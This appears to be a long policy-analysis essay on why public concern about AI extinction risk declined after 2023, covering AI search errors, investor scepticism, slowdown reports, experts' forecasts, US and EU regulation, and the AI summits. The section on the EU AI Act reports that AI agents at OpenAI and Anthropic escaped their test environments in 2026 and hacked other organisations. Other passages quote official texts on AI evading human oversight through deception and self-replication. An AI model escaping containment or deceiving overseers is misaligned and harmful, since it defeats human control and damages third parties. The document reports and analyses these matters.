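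The rebound is a bigger problem for the Tech Panic Cycle, which has no second rise. Concern was back to 45% by spring 2026, when AI was far more familiar than it had been in 2024. A defender could reply that newer AI systems were new enough to start another cycle, but if any new product can do that, the theory is compatible with almost any poll result.

Habituation may have affected the news more than the public. In *“AI” discourse as misinformation*, a short essay for Nieman Lab, Kaiser guessed that his readers might already be tired of articles about AI. He also argued that most people's idea of AI comes from decades of fiction and differs greatly from the technology they can use. Someone who expected AI to be like the computer in a science fiction film, but found a tool that helped with cover letters, could easily conclude that frightening AI was only ever fiction.

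### Glue on pizza

In mid-May 2024 Google began showing all its US users AI Overviews, short AI-written answers at the top of its search results. Within days people were sharing the worst answers. According to the BBC's *Glue pizza and eat rocks*, the tool told some users that they could make cheese stick to pizza with "non-toxic glue" and that geologists recommend eating one rock per day. When a reporter asked whether petrol would cook spaghetti faster, it answered no but gave a recipe for a spicy spaghetti dish made with petrol.

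Google's explanation was fairly convincing. According to its *AI Overviews*, practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, and almost nobody had written about it seriously. One of the few pages on the subject was a satirical article republished by a geological software company, and the tool summarised it faithfully. The advice about glue came from a discussion forum. Many other screenshots, including ones about smoking while pregnant, were fake.

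Google also said it had found policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries. That figure covers only harmful or otherwise forbidden content, so it doesn't measure how often the answers were wrong. On accuracy, the company claimed only that AI Overviews did about as well as the older web page excerpts it displays above search results.

None of this bears much on the risk of extinction, because the researchers who warned of losing control were mostly worried about systems much more capable than a search tool that can't recognise a joke. Errors can even strengthen their case. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Wong that companies that can't prove relatively weak systems are safe can't expect far more powerful ones to be safe. Deborah Raji, a computer scientist who thinks visions of conscious, self-improving machines have little to do with how AI works, told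 him that a model in a hospital or school is more dangerous because of its shortcomings.

Most people who laughed at the pizza error were not weighing arguments, though, and it is hard to fear something ridiculous. This is the best argument that errors weakened the warnings, but chatbots were just as ridiculous in early 2023, when alarm was growing. GPT-4 made up facts, and Google's earlier chatbot, Bard, had what the BBC called a disastrous start.

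In February 2024, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column cited two errors that make it easy to think AI is all hype. Gemini had pictured a founding father as black, and an early ChatGPT model had urged a reporter to leave his wife. But the reporter's conversation took place in February 2023, weeks before the pause letter, and it left him deeply unsettled. How a mistake affects people's fear of AI seems to depend on whether it looks stupid or sinister.

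### Goldman Sachs and Sequoia

Investors' doubts about AI in 2024 were also a reason to doubt that it could kill everyone, because the sales pitch and the warning both assumed that AI would soon be immensely powerful. Scott Rosenberg, a technology editor quoted in the same Axios column, called this a self-serving view for people on both sides. He thought new technologies usually end up being big, but not as big as their promoters promised.

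Goldman Sachs published the best-known expression of those doubts on 25 June 2024. In *Gen AI*, Nathan and Grimberg (2024) asked whether the roughly $1 trillion that companies planned to spend on AI in the coming years would ever pay off. The most prominent sceptic in the report was Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist, who expected AI to raise US productivity by only about 0.5% over ten years.

Acemoglu began with one study's estimate that AI could transform slightly over 20% of the tasks in the economy. Another study suggested that only 23% of those tasks would be worth automating within a decade, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. In experiments, AI reduced labour costs by about 27%. Multiplying 4.6% by 27% gives 1.2%, and because labour is only part of the cost of production, the productivity gain is no more than 0.66%. He lowered this to 0.53% because some tasks are harder for AI to learn.

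Joseph Briggs, an economist at the bank, expected a gain of 9%. He thought costs would fall enough to make many more tasks worth automating, and he included the new kinds of work that AI might create. The weakest step in Acemoglu's estimate is probably the 23% figure, which comes from research on computer vision. Computer vision often requires cameras and custom software at each workplace, while anyone can open a chatbot in a browser.

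Jim Covello, Goldman's head of equity research, was harsher than Acemoglu. He argued that AI would have to solve complex problems to justify its cost, and that it "isn't designed to do" this. Two other Goldman analysts thought the spending would pay off, but the press mostly reported the sceptics' views. 404 Media's *Goldman Sachs* had a headline saying the bank considered AI "Overhyped, Wildly Expensive, and Unreliable", which roughly matched Covello's position and contradicted Briggs's.

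Five days before the Goldman report, Sequoia Capital had published *AI's $600B Question* by the investor David Cahn. Cahn doubled Nvidia's expected annual revenue from AI chips, because chips are about half the cost of a data centre, then doubled the result because the companies that use the chips also need to make a profit. By this calculation, companies would have to earn $600 billion a year from AI. Even on generous assumptions about what the big technology companies would earn, about $500 billion of that was missing. OpenAI had by far the most AI revenue of any startup, at $3.4 billion a year.

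Cahn described a "delusion", which had spread from Silicon Valley to the rest of the world, that everyone would get rich quickly because AGI was coming tomorrow. But he expected AI to create huge economic value, and thought a crash would mainly hurt investors. Critics of his earlier essay had compared spending on AI chips to building railways. He largely agreed, but pointed out that many people lose money in such booms. The railways still changed the world, so a technology can be powerful, and presumably dangerous, even if people lose money investing in it.

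Acemoglu came closest to addressing the warnings themselves, and he gave a real argument against existential risk, though it took up little of a long report about money. He told the bank that current models would almost certainly not come close to HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, within ten years. He also doubted that AI would become superintelligent in the longer term, because he found it hard to imagine a language model posing questions, developing solutions and testing them as people do.

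Some critics drew a different lesson from the same documents. In *Watching the Generative AI Hype Bubble Deflate*, Widder and Hicks saw an inflection point in 2024, when even financiers had started to call AI overvalued. But they argued that the carbon emissions, the pressure on workers and the flood of unreliable text would outlast the bubble. For readers who agreed, disappointment with AI was a reason to worry about these harms instead.

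### The reports of a slowdown

In November 2024, doubts about whether AI was worth the money turned into doubts about whether it was still improving. The Information's *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of ‘GPT’ AI Improvements Slows* started the coverage of a slowdown. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*, OpenAI's next large model, which staff called Orion, improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and it did not consistently beat GPT-4 at programming.

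Bloomberg reported similar trouble elsewhere, in an article that NDTV republished as *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Are Struggling to Build More Advanced AI*. Google's next Gemini model was falling short of the company's expectations. Anthropic had trained a model called Claude 3.5 Opus that beat its predecessor, but by less than it should have, given its size and cost. Good new training data was getting hard to find. "The AGI bubble is bursting a little bit," said Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face.

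The most damaging assessment came from Ilya Sutskever, who had done as much as anyone to persuade the industry that bigger models would be better. He told Reuters that the results from scaling up pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns the patterns of language from an enormous amount of text, had plateaued (Hu and Tong, 2024, *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI*). Axios' *AI's "bigger is better" faith begins to dim* (2024) described Gary Marcus, a scientist who had long predicted a plateau, as taking a victory lap.

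But OpenAI had already found another way to improve its models. In September it had released a preview of o1, a model that spends extra time working through a problem before it answers. The developers take a pre-trained model and train it further to reason in steps. On a hard question, it can try several approaches and discard the bad ones, so using more computing power at that point can produce a better answer. Noam Brown, who worked on o1, told a conference that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds had helped as much as making it 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. The gain may be much smaller for tasks that, unlike poker, have no clear winners and losers, such as writing a poem or a legal opinion.

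All these articles except the paywalled ones described o1 or the new technique at some length, but a reader who saw only the headlines could easily have missed it.

On 20 December OpenAI announced o1's successor, o3. It scored about 76% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI, on which GPT-4o had scored about 5%. So pre-training had plateaued for a while at several companies, but AI as a whole had not stopped improving. The Centre for Future Generations' *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall* had made this point in reply to the November reports, arguing that pre-training is only one part of development. Dario Amodei had said on a podcast that scaling laws were not laws of the universe, and that he would bet on them continuing but wasn't certain.

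Later results have contradicted most of the general claim. In July 2025, according to Wong, a reasoning model from Google DeepMind scored high enough for a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI kept improving quickly through 2026.

Ordinary users had little chance to notice the improvement in late 2024, because reasoning models improved most at mathematics and programming, which someone who used a chatbot to write emails would rarely test. Even in August 2025, when GPT-5 seemed able to do novel mathematics, Wong found it could not reliably count the letter B in "blueberry".

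### What the people giving the warnings predicted

Drew Wilson, a reader commenting on Nirit Weiss-Blatt's Techdirt article about the backlash of 2024, recalled hearing throughout 2023 that AI would make humanity extinct sometime in 2024. That had not happened, and he expected the same people to move the date. Another reader called it "an incredible strawman" to pretend that anyone had expected extinction within 12 months.

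The second reader was much closer to the truth. The pause letter and the extinction statement contain no date for a catastrophe, and the best-known individuals either gave no date or pointed to later years. Some of these forecasts come from articles already mentioned. Hinton gave his range on Twitter, Sutskever and Leike gave theirs in an OpenAI announcement, Amodei made his forecast about biological attacks in testimony to the US Senate, and Yudkowsky gave his second forecast to the Guardian.

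| Who | When | Forecast | For what date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | March 2023 | Everyone dies if someone builds superhuman AI under present conditions | None |
| Geoffrey Hinton | May 2023 | AI becomes smarter than people | 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence" |
| Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | July 2023 | Superintelligence could arrive | This decade |
| Dario Amodei | July 2023 | AI could let many more people carry out large biological attacks | 2025 to 2026 |
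| Dan Hendrycks | 2023 | 80% chance of doom | None |
| Connor Leahy, head of the AI company Conjecture | 2023 | Humanity does not survive | This century, perhaps this decade |
| Dario Amodei | By February 2024 | 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity | None |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | February 2024 | Humanity's remaining time | "More like five years than 50", possibly two |
| Max Tegmark | August 2025 | AI that people could lose control over | 2027 |

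Nobody in the table predicted extinction in 2024. The first forecast to come due was Amodei's about biological attacks, and the evidence on it is mixed. Wong reported that by August 2025, assessments by companies and independent researchers suggested that chatbots had become more useful to someone building a biological weapon. But *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) found no significant difference in whether novices in a real laboratory completed a core set of tasks with and without help from AI models.

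A quiet 2024 should therefore have changed these estimates very little. Suppose that in early 2023 someone put the chance of catastrophe over the next 20 years at 10%, spread evenly. After two years without a catastrophe, 9 of those 10 percentage points would remain, and the new estimate for the remaining 18 years would be 9 divided by 99, or about 9.1%. Only someone who had expected most of the danger in 2023 and 2024 would have needed to change their estimate much.

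It's still easy to see how Drew Wilson got his impression. People who ask for an emergency halt within months sound as if they expect trouble within months. Tegmark also said that there "won't be any humans on the planet in the not-too-distant future", which sounds imminent but gives no date. People who made forecasts without dates couldn't be proved wrong, but nobody else could tell whether a warning had failed or might still come true.

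Many people who worried about AI had made no such forecast. In *What the AI debate is really about*, Yglesias (2024) argued that outside a handful of internet personalities, relatively few of those raising safety concerns said humanity was doomed. He pointed out that nobody calls a supporter of utility regulation an "electricity doomer". But people remembered the louder voices, and a failed prediction could discredit people who had never made it.

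Later forecasts have moved in both directions. In April 2025 several researchers published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI becomes all-powerful by 2027 and kills nearly everyone in 2030. By August two of them, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, had told Wong that they now expected superintelligence somewhat later. But the longer trend is towards earlier dates. Helen Toner says in *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* that people in AI long expected AGI to be many decades away, but most came to expect it within a few years to 20 years. She thinks the exact year matters less than people suppose, because AGI even within 30 years would be a huge deal and many people should be working on it.

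### Weiss-Blatt's backlash

In her Techdirt review of the year, *2023*, Weiss-Blatt called belief in human extinction from AI an "extreme ideology" that had led to extreme proposals for regulation. A year later she described a pattern in which "doomers" frighten people, use the fear to win support for strict rules, and leave those who listened to regret it. Besides SB 1047, her main example was the EU's AI Act, whose lead author, Gabriele Mazzini, admitted that "the regulatory bar maybe has been set too high" and that some companies might find the law too uncertain to operate under.

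She also showed that some campaigners' demands had grown. The pause letter called for a six-month pause, while the 2024 proposal "A Narrow Path" called for one of 20 years. This makes her explanation more plausible when applied to politicians, who had to decide whether to write such demands into law, than to voters, most of whom had never heard of them.

Her best evidence of a failed warning concerns compute thresholds like the one in SB 1047. The Center for AI Safety had proposed banning open-source models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP. Meta trained Llama 2 with more than that and let anyone download it from July 2023, and no disaster followed. Other groups later proposed limits of 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times higher. The venture capitalist Rohit Krishnan joked that the dangerous level was "always just a bit higher than where we are today".

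A regulator can set a threshold for inspections or safety tests while expecting nearly all the large models it covers to be harmless, so the threshold isn't a prediction of danger. But people who would forbid the release of a model must think it dangerous enough to justify losing whatever good it would do, and for Llama 2 that judgment looks wrong.

Mazzini's regret is weaker evidence for her case because he was worried about the burden on European companies, which could be too heavy even if the danger from AI were large. The people she was criticising also continued to get public attention after the backlash. In April 2026 Weiss-Blatt (2026), in *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance*, attacked a new documentary for giving Yudkowsky a place alongside the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li.

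### Whether disappointment reduced concern

No pollster seems to have compared concern about AI among people who thought progress had slowed and people who didn't. Any effect of that belief on public concern has to be guessed from dates, and the dates mostly don't support one. Most of the fall in concern about extinction had happened by March 2024, before AI Overviews, the Goldman and Sequoia papers and the November reports of a slowdown. YouGov polled people in late November and early December 2024, about two weeks after the November reports, but concern had barely changed since March.

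This view fits better with an eight-point fall, between March and December 2024, in the share of Americans who expected AI to have negative effects on society. The glue episode, the financial doubts and the slowdown reports all came in that period. People who had decided that AI was overhyped might well expect it to do less harm. But they should also have expected it to do less good, and a fall in pessimism alone doesn't show whether people were disappointed with AI or had come to like it more.

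Habituation fits the timing better, because it would have started as soon as people began using chatbots. It is also consistent with Gallup's finding that by 2024 more than half of Americans thought AI did equal amounts of harm and good, which is roughly how people talk about familiar technologies such as cars or television.

Investors' beliefs are the easiest to observe, and as a group investors did not act as if AI had stalled. *The End Of Investors' GenAI Honeymoon* (Kantrowitz, 2024) reported growing doubts among them that July. But Nvidia had become the world's most valuable company in the week Cahn published his essay, and it regained that position from Apple in October. Axios reported that large technology companies were on course to spend $200 billion on AI that year.

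## The view that new laws and orders made the problem look handled

The main government measures on AI came during the main fall in public concern, while most of the events that made AI look overhyped came after it. Between July and December 2023, the White House obtained safety promises from 15 AI companies, President Biden signed an executive order on AI, Britain and the United States set up institutes to test advanced models, and the European Union agreed on a broad AI law.

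On this view, existential risk lost attention because new laws and orders made governments seem to be handling it, whether or not the measures worked. Journalists no longer had a story about whether anyone would act. Politicians could point to what they had already done, and everybody else could assume that someone was dealing with the problem.

Hardly anyone seems to have made the whole argument in print, though critics of particular measures have made parts of it. Miller and Hendrix (2024), in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*, quote Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, who called a series of Senate meetings on AI a "stalling tactic" that had diverted the momentum to regulate. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, warn that a public pledge "can give the illusion that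 the company is taking significant action". Neither group was trying to explain why people stopped talking about extinction, and the claim that new laws and orders were the cause is mostly an inference from the dates.

### The companies' promises

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Several of the commitments concerned catastrophic risk. The companies promised to red-team their models, which means having insiders and outsiders test them for dangerous abilities such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. They also promised to share information about risks with governments and each other, and to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

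The July promises covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, which excluded GPT-4. Nobody was responsible for checking whether companies kept the promises, and companies faced no penalty for breaking them.

Wang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no tests and searched for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each of the 16 companies had passed them. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero in that area.

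The security scores are less alarming than they look, because a company scored zero if it published no evidence, and companies have good reason not to describe their defences to thieves. Some of the 11 companies barely develop models of their own, and Meta gives away the weights of many of its models. But almost a year and a half after the first promises, outsiders could find no evidence for nearly half of what the companies had agreed to do.

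### Biden's executive order

Biden signed his order on 30 October 2023. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) runs to 36 pages and covers fraud, discrimination, jobs, privacy and much else. The duty most relevant to existential risk takes up less than a page. It required companies to report on their most powerful models under the Defense Production Act, a law that gives presidents some power over industry for national defence. Companies had to tell the government what they were training or planning to train, who held the models' weights, how the weights were protected, and how the models performed in red-team tests.

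The order explicitly addressed loss of control. The duty applied to "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples of how a model might do so: making it much easier for non-experts to build weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, or "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

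Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that also appeared in SB 1047. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. Owners of computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second had to report them too. At full theoretical speed, a cluster of that size would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days, so the government would also know about the machines able to train a model that large.

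But the order gave officials information about these models without any new power to stop them. Companies didn't need a licence to train a model or a minimum test result to release one. Until the government wrote testing guidelines, companies only had to hand over results from tests they had chosen to run. The general threshold was almost certainly too high to cover any model then on sale, since a16z's count of the largest models the following August used a cut-off less than a third as high.

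Reporting was still a sensible first step, because nobody knew exactly what a dangerous model would look like and a president can't create a licensing system without powers from Congress. The order also looked like a large step at the time. GZERO Media (2023) quoted an analyst who called it the most detailed set of AI policy prescriptions from the executive branch in US history. That was probably true, but a detailed order can require very little of the companies building the most powerful models.

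Biden's order was also easy to undo. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, as he had promised during the campaign, so it lasted less than 15 months. In June 2026 he signed a new order that covers advanced models. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, some of the new order's tasks resemble those in Biden's, but its oversight of models is voluntary and it requires no licence or advance approval.

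### The safety institutes

Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes in the week of the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. The American one was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency that writes technical standards. Both institutes were to test advanced models for dangerous abilities and develop better tests. Neither could force a company to hand over a model or stop it from releasing one.

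A government body with "safety" in its name can easily sound more powerful than it is. A June 2025 commentary in The Japan Times complained that the Trump administration had "hollowed out a regulatory body" that tested AI models, but the American institute had never been a regulator.

The testing also continued after the change of president. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and by June 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had all agreed to let it test models for national security risks before release, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. Although these agreements are also voluntary, the institute may have had more practical effect than the reporting duty. The institute attracted much less notice than Biden's order as a whole.

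### The EU AI Act

The European Union passed a law, the AI Act, that is backed by fines. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, mainly to regulate particular uses of AI such as screening job applicants. Legislators later added rules for general-purpose models.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states reach a deal |
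| March 2024 | The Parliament approves the Act by 523 votes to 46 |
| May 2024 | The member states give final approval |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gains the power to enforce those duties |

The strictest of these duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act defines broadly to include harm to public safety or to society as a whole. A model counts if it has "high impact capabilities". The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* explains that the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold, has them. The Commission can also add models trained with less.

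Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks they might pose across the EU, according to Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024). They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The EU's requirement to reduce risk goes further than Biden's earlier request that companies disclose their safety measures.

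Each of the first four steps in the table was an occasion to report that Europe had regulated AI, but all four came before the developers of the largest models had any duties under the Act. This delay is fairly normal for EU legislation, since companies need time to prepare and officials need time to write guidance. But it meant that the Act did not constrain those developers while attention faded.

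The Commission can now inspect models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It soon had reason to consider using these powers, because in the summer of 2026 AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and hacked other organisations, including Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

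The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about this in October. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that it was still assessing their replies on 6 December. Formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. According to Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, the Act exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers incidents that began during internal tests. The Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their own testing. If it can't make that case, Europe's main AI law may not cover one of the clearest examples so far of AI systems getting out of their developers' control.

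### From Schumer's forums to a roadmap

The main effort in the US Congress ended in a document. In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, argued that ordinary committee hearings were not enough for AI and promised "Insight Forums". Between September and December, he and three other senators, one Democrat and two Republicans, held nine of these forums behind closed doors with more than 150 experts.

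The eighth forum, on 6 December, was about doomsday scenarios. Schumer recalled the pause letter in his opening remarks. He then gave each of the 17 participants up to thirty seconds to state their "p(doom)", the probability they put on AI ending in catastrophe, and their "p(hope)", according to Miller's *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (2023). Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023) reports that one participant called it "kind of surreal" and that Schumer declined to give a number of his own.

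Stuart Russell, the Berkeley researcher, objected to the question because people can still decide how much danger to accept, so estimating it is not like forecasting the weather. He also noticed that the participants who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was encouraged that the Senate was discussing the subject at all. But apart from the four hosts, only two senators attended any part of the session.

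Schumer seemed to take the warnings seriously. In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023), he said that "we must create and enforce guardrails" against short-term and long-term risks. He also called research on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend, key to reducing existential risk.

The four senators in the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published their roadmap on 15 May 2024. They mentioned "potential doomsday scenarios" in the introduction, but their most concrete request was for at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation outside defence. The section on safeguarding against AI risks is little more than a page long. The senators encouraged companies not to release systems that fail industry standards, and asked Senate committees to work out when the law should require testing before release. They also asked the committees to define AGI and estimate how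 likely it was and how dangerous it would be. Schumer had put a version of that question to 17 experts five months earlier.

GZERO Media's *Chuck Schumer’s light-touch plan for AI* called Schumer's plan "more of a spending plan than a vision for real regulation". In *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks*, Schumer described innovation as "our north star" and said he hoped the committees would pass laws by the end of the year. In *Senate Leadership Releases Sweeping AI Policy Agenda* (2024), the law firm Mintz judged that comprehensive AI legislation remained unlikely in that Congress, which passed none.

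Kak and West's accusation of stalling is plausible, because the forums and the roadmap took up most of a year and left the committees little time before the election. But Congress might not have passed a law even without the forums. Hawley and Blumenthal had a licensing plan ready when the forums began, and it never became law. Congress had also failed for years to pass a general data privacy law, which had much wider support than rules to prevent extinction from AI.

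In the reactions that Miller and Hendrix collected, most critics' main worry was not existential risk. Civil rights groups wanted protection from biased algorithms, and one of their leaders compared the roadmap to a treadmill. Matt Mittelsteadt, of the free-market Mercatus Center, complained instead that senators had paid too much attention to "overhyped, unempirical apocalyptic risks".

The secrecy of the forums may have mattered more than the delay. The Senate's most direct discussion of human extinction took place without cameras, so the public had to rely on what participants told reporters afterwards. An open hearing at which scientists and investors gave their odds of catastrophe would probably have been a much bigger story.

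### Whether the public felt reassured

The new measures do not seem to have reassured most Americans. In August 2024, when Biden's order was still in force and the AI Act had just become law, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 5,410 adults for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. About six in ten worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far, including 64% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans.

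About 62% of them also had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. Among the 1,013 AI experts surveyed, the figures were 53% and 55%.

These questions were about AI in general, so many respondents may have been thinking of jobs or false information. A single poll also can't rule out that people wanted stricter rules but felt calmer than they had a year earlier. Still, it is hard to believe that most Americans stopped worrying about extinction because they thought the government had dealt with the risk.

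If the order had calmed people, Trump's revocation of it should have alarmed them. In YouGov's polls, concern about extinction barely moved between December 2024 and March 2025, six weeks after the revocation. Concern had risen by June, but by then the revocation was no longer news. Most people had probably never heard of the reporting duty, so adding or removing it could not affect them much.

The view is more convincing for politicians and journalists, who did know about these measures. Even so, the order did not stop Romney and his colleagues from proposing federal oversight of extreme risks in April 2024, or California's legislature from passing SB 1047 that August. Action in one place can also become an argument for action elsewhere. In response to the roadmap, Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology urged Congress to act, pointing out that the EU had moved ahead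 and that states were starting to fill the void.

No researcher seems to have asked editors why they ran fewer stories about extinction, so for journalists the view remains a guess. Schumer is the best example among politicians. His year of work on AI had produced no law, but he told the Senate that the day he released the roadmap was "immensely satisfying".

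## The view that governments changed the subject at the AI summits

Governments also discussed AI at summits, whose names changed quickly. Britain held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, South Korea and Britain held the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and France held the AI Action Summit in February 2025. France had chosen that name by the time of the Seoul summit, so people who followed AI policy knew for most of 2024 that the next summit would not have "safety" in its name.

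Many safety advocates complained that governments had turned the summits away from AI risk. If this contributed to the decline in attention, it probably did so through officials and journalists. At Bletchley, heads of government had treated the warnings as a serious subject for diplomacy. Fifteen months later, the Paris agenda was mainly about jobs, innovation and access to AI, and anyone who judged the danger by what governments discussed could assume it had passed.

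### What governments agreed

| | Bletchley Park | Seoul | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 1–2 November 2023 | 21–22 May 2024 | 10–11 February 2025 |
| Agenda | Risks from the most advanced models | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, global governance |
| Catastrophic risk | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "Severe risks", including AI that evades human oversight | Loss of control not on the agenda |
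| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union |
| Main results | A plan to test models before release; a scientific report commissioned | Safety commitments from 16 companies; an interim scientific report | A joint statement; plans for a foundation to support public datasets and a coalition on AI's environmental impact |

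Even at Bletchley, governments used milder language than the people who signed the extinction statement. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, says the most advanced models have "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". It does not use the words "extinction" or "existential". The signatories, who included China and the United States, were worried about misuse and about "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They also called privacy, bias and human rights critically important.

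Some of the roughly 150 people at Bletchley wanted to go much further. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records suggestions that developers should have to prove some models safe before releasing them, and that AI running critical infrastructure should have an infallible off-switch. Several participants thought companies' voluntary promises would eventually have to become law. Governments adopted none of these ideas, but Britain expected them to return to the subject at future "AI Safety Summits" in South Korea and France.

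The Seoul meeting was smaller. Leaders met online for one session, and ministers met in person the next day. Britain and South Korea had announced in April that the meeting would cover innovation and inclusivity as well as safety, according to the UK government's *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park*.

Yet the ministers in Seoul described loss of control more precisely than the Bletchley Declaration had. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces their statement, which accepted that a model could pose severe risks by evading human oversight through "manipulation and deception, or autonomous replication and adaptation". Autonomous replication means that an AI system copies itself to other computers without permission. This is close to what Hinton and Yudkowsky had feared, and 27 countries signed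 the statement six months after attention to safety had supposedly peaked. They also said they would work on thresholds for severe risk and have proposals ready before the Paris summit. China took part in the discussions but did not sign, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

The larger change came in Paris. Neuillé (2025) pointed out in *From Safety To Action* that the subjects of the earlier summits were still covered under "Trust in AI", one of the five themes, but were no longer central. The sessions ran in parallel, so a delegate could attend both days without hearing about safety. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, "action" largely meant getting people to adopt AI.

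Twice as many countries signed the statement in Paris as had signed at Bletchley, but Business Standard reported that the United States and Britain refused. Those two governments had done the most to put catastrophic risk on the international agenda. The American refusal is unlikely to have been a protest on behalf of safety, since Vance complained about hand-wringing at the same summit.

### France's industrial aims

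President Macron put Anne Bouverot, an engineer and former telecommunications executive, in charge of the Paris summit. She had just co-chaired the government's French Artificial Intelligence Commission, which delivered a national strategy, *AI* (2024), that March. The commission mainly feared that France would fall behind the United States and become irrelevant, according to *Introduction to French AI Policy*, a critical account from the safety community.

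*France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* (Pouget, 2024) reports that the commission largely dismissed existential risk as hype. The commission suggested that governments were using the risk to justify rules that would keep newcomers out and leave AI to the mostly American companies that already dominated it. This suggestion extends Andreessen's argument about bootleggers to countries.

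The commission gave the example of an American requirement that cloud computing providers report foreigners who train powerful models. The French saw this as a way to slow foreign competitors and make economic espionage easier. They had some reason to be suspicious, because the United States was openly trying to stay ahead in AI. But, as Pouget pointed out, the Americans also made their own companies report, which they would not have done if the rule were meant only to hold back foreigners.

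France had a competitor to protect in Mistral, a Paris startup that lets people download many of its models and was worth about $6 billion by mid-2024. France had nearly sunk the EU's AI Act while trying to weaken its rules for powerful models. Harris had already stretched the word "existential" to cover one man's health insurance. In May 2024 Macron applied it to France's future income, calling AI "an existential battle, on which our ability to create wealth will depend" in a speech quoted in Global Government Forum's *France appoints first AI minister*.

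The commission did worry about other risks, including lost jobs, the erasure of languages and the concentration of power in a few companies. These are real problems, though several are also good reasons to support a French AI company.

South Korea's ministers also brought their country's interests to the summit, though these were less obvious. The Seoul statement encourages the use of low-power AI chips, an unusual detail in a diplomatic text and one that suits South Korea because Samsung makes chips there.

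### The countries and critics who wanted a wider agenda

Bouverot gave a different reason for widening the agenda. In a podcast interview with the Washington AI Network (2024) that July, she said the summit should not be "only a conversation for the happy few". Wherever she went, people asked how countries in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia could get the computing power, data and training to take part in AI.

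This was a reasonable priority for those countries. A government with no large AI developer on its territory can do little to stop a model from escaping control, but it can help its hospitals and schools get useful software. Pouget thought many countries were most concerned about missing out.

Several poorer countries signed the Bletchley declaration, including Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Indonesia and the Philippines. But the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) shows that the plan to test models before release came from a separate session of ten rich countries, the EU and AI companies. The same ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul, where inclusivity was an official goal. France invited India to co-chair the Paris summit and got a much broader list of signatories.

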